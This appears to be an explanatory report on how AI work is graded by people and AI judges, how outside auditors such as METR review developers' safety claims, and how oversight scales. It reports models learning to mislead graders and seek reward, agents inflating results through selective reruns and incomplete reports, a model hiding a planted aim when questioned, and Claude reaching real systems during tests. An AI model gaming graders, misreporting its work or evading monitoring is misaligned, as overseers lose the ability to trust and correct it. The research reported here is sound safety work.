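A kappa of 0.53 is not unusual for professional judgements. The experts who graded legal and financial answers for PRBench reached 0.589. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how well current AI could do job tasks. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two graders.

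Academic reviewers do worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Those figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of about 0.33. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can do good research, especially if its developer submitted many papers and reported only the successes.

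### Two tests that people grade

OpenAI's GDPval covers legal documents, spreadsheets, engineering designs and other work from 44 occupations. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation read the request and supporting files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, usually including one by a human professional.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI had each model produce three versions of the work for each of the 220 tasks in its public set, and three experts graded each version. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

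Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts, counting a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as half an agreement. Graders who tossed a coin would agree 50% of the time, so these experienced professionals agreed only 21 percentage points more often than chance. Averaging many comparisons still gives a useful overall score, but one expert's verdict on one piece of work is unreliable.

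*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which is whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, floor plans and web games. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. The researchers first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the individual criteria and still fall short of professional standards, as an ugly logo with the right colours, size and text might.

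The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading one agent takes about 137 hours. They could work quickly because most failures were obvious. Burnham recalls the paper's first author describing an agent that was asked to draw the Superman logo and produced an unrecognisable blob.

Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but almost all the work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. If two evaluators each passed 4% of the work at random, they would agree 92.3% of the time. With that pass rate, the reported agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.27.

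The researchers expected agreement to fall as the work improved. The share of projects that the best agent completed rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). An evaluator can reject a blob in seconds, but might need an hour to notice that a convincing floor plan has a door in the wrong place. As models improve, each human grade may therefore take longer, at least until the work is good enough that nobody needs to check it.

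### Expert criteria applied by an AI judge

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 as a judge to decide which expert-written criteria each piece of medical advice meets. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. To check its grading, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same criteria. On five of the benchmark's seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

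APEX-Agents, which tests agents on corporate law, management consulting and investment banking, uses the same division of labour. In one task Burnham describes, about whether a data breach violated European privacy law, an answer loses a point if it doesn't explain how a particular clause applies. Burnham finds it believable that a model can grade something so specific, but is much more sceptical of AI judges that assess overall quality.

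Whoever writes the criteria also has to anticipate what a good answer might contain, which is easier when everything the grader needs is in the files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and its main reservation is that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A week that a lawyer spends finding out what a client really wants would be much harder to grade with a list of criteria.

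### How closely AI judges match experts

The available comparisons mostly support Burnham's distinction. On PRBench's individual criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts slightly more than they agreed with each other. On GDPval, where the judge had to compare whole pieces of work, an AI grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, against 71% between experts. This gap is larger than it appears because coin-tossing would give 50% agreement. Above that level, the AI grader had about three-quarters of the experts' agreement.

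Research papers may be even harder to grade. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* examines an AI reviewer that gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap between human reviewers' scores for the two groups was 1.52 points. This comparison somewhat favours people, because their scores presumably helped decide which papers were accepted. A small gap could also be informative if the AI reviewer gave nearly every paper a similar score. Even so, 0.25 points is a weak basis for deciding whether to accept a paper.

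These judges are older than the best models of late 2026, which probably grade better. But the newer models could still have some of the same biases, and a firm should test for them.

- **Favouring related models.** GDPval's AI grader matched experts less well when it graded work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Using a judge from another developer may help.
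- **Favouring a position.** In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of answers in both orders. It gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Running each comparison both ways and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes most of the harm.
- **Favouring length.** Zheng and colleagues also found that some judges preferred an answer after it had been padded with repetition. GPT-4 mostly resisted this.
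- **General leniency.** Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents send drafts of their papers to several AI reviewers. One recommended accepting early drafts that the others thought poor, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Anyone who can choose between judges can choose the most generous.

To test a judge on contract memos, the firm could take 50 good ones and make two altered copies of each, one twice as long with no new content and one with an invented clause. The longer copy should not score higher than the original, and the copy with the invented clause should score much lower.

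### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

An AI judge doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, as long as someone measures its errors. Suppose it grades 10,000 memos and passes 70%. The firm chooses 400 of them at random, and lawyers grade these without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 32 memos that the lawyers failed, and failed 8 that they passed. On the sample, its pass rate was therefore 24/400, or six percentage points, higher than the lawyers'. The corrected rate is

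judge's rate on all memos − (judge's rate on the sample − lawyers' rate on the sample)

which is 70% − 6%, or 64%.

The margin of error is about three percentage points. Without the judge, the lawyers' 400 grades would give a margin of nearly five points, and the lawyers would have to grade about 950 memos, more than twice as many, to reduce it to three.

How much the judge saves depends on how often it agrees with the lawyers. If the two had disagreed on 80 memos instead of 40, and the judge had still been six points too generous overall, the margin would have been 4.3 points, hardly better than without the judge.

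A firm comparing two models needs a separate sample for each, because the judge may be biased towards one of them. If the judge gives both models a 70% pass rate, but that figure is six points too high for the first and accurate for the second, the second is actually six points better.

The correction also applies only to the average and doesn't show which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong. This is a serious limitation in training, where every verdict is a reward, so the model learns something false from each bad memo that passes.

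### Models that learn to please the grader

Training against a grader can also make the grader less reliable. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. They approved more answers after the training, although the models had not become more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

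If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers that graders accept adds 12 points to its pass rate, even if the answers are no better. The effect would probably be smaller for an expert with an hour to spend, and today's models are very different from those in the experiment. But the experiment is a good reason to measure a grader's catch rate on the finished model's work, since a rate measured before training may be too high.

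A model may also act on what it believes about its grader, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in it implied that the grader rewarded even ones, and a model late in training answered 4.

It is difficult to measure this by simply telling a model what the grader wants, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs with further training. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.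 The other learned the opposite. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. If both copies followed the leadership instead, the gap would be negative. Setting the grader's preference against the leadership's matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

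Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task.

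The measure seems to detect what it is supposed to. The average gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way, but its trainers also thought it had picked up the habit more weakly.

These results show that a high mark can partly reflect what a model has learned about its grader. A developer can check for this by having some work graded by people whose criteria it has never used in training. If a model does well with its usual judge and much worse with new graders of similar strictness, the usual score is probably too high. The results don't show how common reward-seeking is in the models people use now, because o3 dates from 2025 and the versions tested were never released.

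### When the reader has to know the subject

Research is hard to grade because a paper can look convincing to anyone who doesn't know the field. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

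The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable. But one agent tried a handful of ways to detect that a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

An AI reviewer had made almost the same criticism. In both cases, the final AI review included many of the authors' main objections but mixed them with minor ones. The agents treated all the objections alike and added caveats instead of starting again. The authors contributed mainly by recognising which faults were fatal.

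The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it was right to reject both papers. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so a test of whether an AI reviewer can judge research must also include good papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. However, the question behind one of the papers led to similar failures when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

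*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's technique appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and a fairer comparison reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

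Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when nothing has improved. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report didn't mention its reruns. Both reports also presented ideas as new while barely acknowledging the work they came from.

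Nobody could have discovered the reruns from Sol's report alone. A grader of research therefore needs the full record of the experiments, knowledge of earlier work, and time to use both. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation, and their agents gave up attractive claims when experiments failed. The results may differ because Owen and Bye's agents had a number to beat, but the two studies also used different models.

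Newer models still make mistakes that only an informed reader would notice. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye judged models by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. On average, the best models met 65% of the criteria, but all of their work would have needed revision or been rejected. In a follow-up test the next month, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

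### Grading the answers or checking the judges

People will probably spend most of their grading time checking AI judges, because there are far too many answers to grade directly. Having people grade a million training attempts, at an hour each, would take about 500 people a full year. Checking an AI judge with 400 human grades in each of 50 kinds of work would take 20,000 hours, or ten people for a year. Repeating the checks every month would take 120 people, however many attempts the judge graded.

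People will keep grading work directly for longest where each piece is large and unusual, as in research, or where nobody has shown that an AI judge is reliable. People still judged every project in the Remote Labor Index's July 2026 update, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Grading can also become unnecessary when a model does a task well enough. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

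Checking AI judges against human grades will stay useful only while the human grades are better than the judge's. To test this, the firm can take cases where the judge and a lawyer disagree and show both sets of reasons to a second lawyer, without saying which came from whom. If the second lawyer usually agrees with the first lawyer, the firm can use the human sample to correct the judge. If the second lawyer usually agrees with the judge, the corrections are making the results worse, and the firm would do better to keep the judge's verdicts and have lawyers look only at the disputed cases.

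## Auditing models and the companies that build them

An auditor checks whether a claim about a whole model, or about the company that built it, is true, whereas a grader judges a single piece of work. A government, for example, might want to know whether a developer's models could sabotage its research without anyone noticing. Auditors have to come from outside the team that built the model, and much of the debate about auditing is over how independent they should be.

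### What an audit can examine

| Subject | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | Does the model do a particular thing, such as hide information from users? | Tests of the model |
| A developer's safety claims | Does the company's evidence support what it says about risk? | Internal records, interviews and tests |
| Legal compliance | Has the company done what the law requires? | Published documents and records, compared with the law |

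A company can do well in one kind of audit and badly in another. A developer with a weak safety plan can fully comply with a law that only requires it to publish a plan and follow it. A safety claim can also be true even if the company hasn't shown that it is. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a no.

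### From a claim to a published finding

Suppose a developer says that its monitoring would catch a model that tampered with the company's code. The auditor first has to turn this into a claim specific enough to test. For example, the claim could be that from January to June, the monitoring covered at least 95% of the sessions in which a model could change important code, and would have caught at least 90% of serious tampering.

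The auditor then negotiates access. The agreement should cover which models and records the auditor will see, who pays, and whether the company can edit or block the findings. The auditor should settle these terms before starting, because a company that dislikes the early results has little reason to offer the auditor favorable terms.

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 90% of the sessions in which a model tampers with code. An auditor can test this by having a model tamper with code in 200 sessions and mixing these with ordinary ones. If the monitoring catches 160 of the 200, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the company's claim is almost certainly false.

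This test can't show whether the monitoring was switched on everywhere. To find that out, the auditor needs the company's records and has to check that they are complete. Anthropic learned the importance of that check in 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent did the search and found three break-ins to real systems, but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside examiner, to review, and then found a fourth break-in.

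Interviews help auditors find problems that nobody wrote down. An engineer may say that the team ignores most alerts on Fridays, or that one group's sessions never reach the monitor. Auditors should talk to engineers without their managers present, then check what they say against the records.

When weighing the evidence, the auditor should ask how each piece would have looked if the claim were false. Staff would probably say they trust the monitoring either way, so a survey of them is weaker evidence than the 200 planted sessions, whose results would have been different.

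Finally, the auditor publishes its review and says what the company removed and whether it mattered. If the company corrects its own report after seeing a draft of the review, readers should still be able to see what was wrong with the earlier version. METR made this possible in May by publishing its original review of Anthropic's claim together with an updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and recommending the original to readers.

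### What each level of access can show

| The auditor has | It can conclude | It can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's public documents | Whether the argument makes sense | That the facts are wrong or selective |
| The ability to send the model prompts | That the model can or does do certain things | Rare behaviour, and abilities the tests failed to bring out |
| The same, plus the model's visible reasoning and the company's answers | Whether the company's own measurements fit the auditor's | That the company left something out |
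| The model's parameters and training data | Whether training has left signs of a hidden aim | An aim that leaves no sign the auditor recognises |
| Access like an employee's | Whether safeguards work in practice | What nobody recorded or remembers |

Prompting alone is a good way to prove that a model can do something, but a poor way to prove that it can't. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, so the tasks could not show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from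 Anthropic.

Rare behaviour is hard for auditors to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 tests. At a company that runs a million sessions a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times daily. The tests also have to resemble real use, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

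To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also had ten working days to test the model with its reasoning visible. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could edit its summary, although METR approved the final text. An auditor working this way can check whether a company's account is consistent, but the company chooses most of the evidence.

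METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models that they used internally, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how the companies control them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also came to prefer examining a whole company at regular intervals to examining each model at its release. This preference makes sense because a model can do damage inside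 a company months before the public can use it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

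The next month, METR published a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Deeper access therefore made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for the public to check.

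### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Outside review of a developer's whole argument about risk is quite new. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first such argument, written as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic published it with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR. For its review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, reading five passages withheld from the public and asking more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

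Anthropic's next full report, *Risk Report* (2026), was much longer. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2, and makes eight main claims. Anthropic argues that the models probably don't have strong abilities that they could hide from its tests, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It also argues that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but it calls harm from misalignment that appears everywhere only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

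In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in October. They read only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They started before METR got its wider access. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

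Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

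That second criticism matters a great deal, because a clean result is only as good as the method's catch rate. Let p be the probability of serious hidden misalignment before anyone looks, and c the probability that the tests would find it. If they find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the remaining probability is

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

If p is 10%, tests with an 80% catch rate reduce it to about 2%, but tests with a 30% catch rate reduce it only to about 7%. A company that doesn't know its tests' catch rate can't tell which figure applies.

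The reviewers' reason for agreeing also weakens as models become more capable, so nobody should apply the October verdict to a stronger model. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has a 7% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards fail half the time. The risk is 0.07 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.035%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.75%, fifty times as high.

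The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The reviewers couldn't publish the examples, but they could say how the examples changed their opinion, which is probably the most useful thing an auditor can do with secret evidence.

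METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the same report after seeing far more material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

### Testing the auditors

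These reviews can't show how often auditors miss something, because nobody knew what there was to find. To measure that, researchers have hidden a fault in a model and asked people to look for it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and attributed them to reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They trained a language model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited some quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Its answers did not reveal this aim when it was asked about it.

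Four teams then had three days to discover what was wrong with the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and got it to write the user's side of a conversation, where it withheld less information. The fourth team, which could only send prompts, did not find the aim.

The result suggests that access matters more than cleverness, but four teams are a small sample, and the fourth might have failed with full access too. The task was also easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents that described the quirks. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data would probably contain nothing so obvious.

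Anthropic then gave the same model to AI agents to audit. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. A second type of agent, which holds many varied conversations with a model and follows up on anything odd, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts have a 75% chance of including at least one success. But on average only one or two of the ten reports would be right. Agents can make investigation very easy and still leave someone with the difficult task of recognising which reports are right.

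*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. The researchers gave an auditing agent different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent. It did best with tools that generate varied prompts for the model, even though it also had tools for examining the model's internals. Behaviours that the researchers planted by training on documents were easier to find than those planted by training on demonstrations. A high success rate on one type of planted fault is therefore weak evidence of success on other types, and weaker still for faults that nobody planted.

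Some tools also need a version of the model that is known to be safe, which the auditor of a new model may not have. An activation oracle, for example, is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. Researchers at LASR Labs found that oracles did significantly worse when they were built from the suspect model instead of a safe version of it, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). However, the researchers tested a worst case, in which the model already showed its faults fully. An oracle built on an early stage of training might still work on a later one.

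### What software does in an audit now

Software does nearly all the reading. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A program flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken more than 380 people a year, or about 770,000 hours in total. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were at least as serious.

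But Claude reviewed only what the program flagged, and the program could flag only signs that someone had thought to look for. Claude was also reviewing Claude models, so it may have judged the same actions acceptable as they did. An auditor could test both steps by planting disguised break-ins among the transcripts and having people read a random sample of the transcripts the program had not flagged.

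Software can do much of the testing too. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in 2025, starts from a short instruction, such as to test whether a model will help cover up a fraud. An AI auditor invents a company, plays its staff, simulates the tools and talks to the model for many turns. An AI judge then scores the conversation and picks out the worst cases for people to read. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 instructions. In some conversations, models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A person had to decide whether the models were dangerously prone to act on their own or were just following the cues of an unrealistic story.

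People still choose what to look for and which claim the evidence has to support. They also negotiate for access, persuade staff to talk and decide when to stop. A model could probably advise on all of these already. *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of whether the misalignment section's case for the safety of Anthropic's models is sound. Claude's criticisms may well be good, but no outsider would accept its review in place of METR's, even if the two were identical.

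### Who requires outside examiners

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but lets the developers do this themselves. The main outside examiner is the European Commission, which can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

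The Act's code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

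California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by saying it used none. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach and also relies on disclosure.

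International promises are looser. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" that they promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

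Much of the current demand for deep audits therefore comes from companies that choose to be audited. They let auditors in because they want governments, customers or their own staff to believe them, and they can stop when that no longer seems worthwhile. Only the Commission can compel a company to give access, and it will need people who know what to ask for.

### Whether outside audits can be trusted

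In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

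Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The evaluators are less independent than those supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. Even with these rules, friendship or the fear of losing access after a harsh report could still influence evaluators.

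METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. It called one argument far from adequate while Anthropic could still have blocked publication, and it said in May that it would probably have disagreed with another if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But in both cases, and again in November, METR agreed that the risk was low. It has not yet found that Anthropic should stop using a valuable model, so we don't know whether the arrangement would survive such a finding. A regulator could make the auditor less dependent on the developer by choosing the auditor, paying it from a fee charged to all developers and guaranteeing its access for several years. Article 92 already lets the Commission appoint its own experts, so Europe could do part of this without a new law.

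There are too few qualified evaluators, even though six at each of ten developers would make only 60 jobs. A good candidate has to understand how the newest models are trained, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. More auditors without it would not help much. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has also brought in the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, so not every evaluator needs to understand everything.

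The lack of an agreed standard is a deeper problem. AI auditors often have to use the developer's own definition of acceptable risk, which the developer can change, whereas accountants check a company's books against rules that other people wrote. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it measured against a threshold for the automation of AI research that Anthropic had updated in that same report.

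Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

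This is a good answer to the lack of a standard, because nobody can write a sensible one without knowing what companies do now. But it depends on companies letting the evidence be published, and in November Anthropic withheld most of what METR had found most useful. The evidence that best shows how fast a company's research is moving may also help its rivals most. A second auditor could partly solve this by reviewing the same secret material and publishing its own verdict. If the two auditors disagree, readers learn that the judgement was close, even if they never see the evidence.

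Audits can also reassure people without informing them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed METR's October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but a busy reader will remember the second half. An auditor can make this less likely by giving its main reason in the same sentence as its verdict and saying what would change its mind. For example, "The risk is low because the models can't yet do this, and we would not call it low for a model that could" is much harder to use as an endorsement.

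### Which reason keeps people in the job

People still audit models partly because, for now, they are better at it than AI agents. An agent working alone found a model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, while three of four human teams found it. But those results date from 2025, when agents ran on weaker models than today's, and the teams didn't all have the same access. People's advantage will shrink as agents improve, and it may already be gone for planted faults. To test whether people still have an advantage, a developer could collect faults that people discovered by accident in real models, give agents the records from before each discovery, and count how many faults the agents would have caught.

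Accountability is a weaker reason to keep humans in AI auditing than one might expect. An accountant who signs a false audit can lose their licence, but AI auditors are not licensed. If METR is wrong about a model, it risks little besides its reputation. Accountability could become a stronger reason if governments license auditors or make them liable for negligence. It would weaken again if governments accepted an insurer's guarantee instead, although no insurer could compensate everyone for a catastrophe.

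Audits still need people mainly for the sake of independence. Software already reads most of the transcripts, but even a model that did the whole audit as well and as cheaply as a person would not remove this need, because the question is whether to trust the models and the company that controls them. An auditing model from another developer would help, and a company that won't show its secrets to a rival could run a model with public parameters on its own computers. But someone would still have to make sure that the company hadn't tampered with that model or with the files it reads.

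That need would weaken if outsiders could confirm what a company had done without trusting anyone inside it, for instance through tamper-proof records of every training run, or if people came to trust an AI auditor that no developer controlled. It could also weaken for a worse reason, if companies stopped letting auditors in and no law required access. Even if the need lasts, the work takes few people. METR's team at Anthropic needs only six, and better software would let them examine much more.

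## Supervising systems that outpace their supervisors

METR's six people at Anthropic can look at only a small part of what the company's models do, and they may not be able to judge everything they see. Anyone who supervises a very capable model has both problems. Hiring more reviewers means more of the work can be checked, but it doesn't help with a proof that none of them can follow.

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided. Most give the reviewer another model as a helper. The helper can be wrong too, so it is useful only if its help is easier to judge than the work itself.

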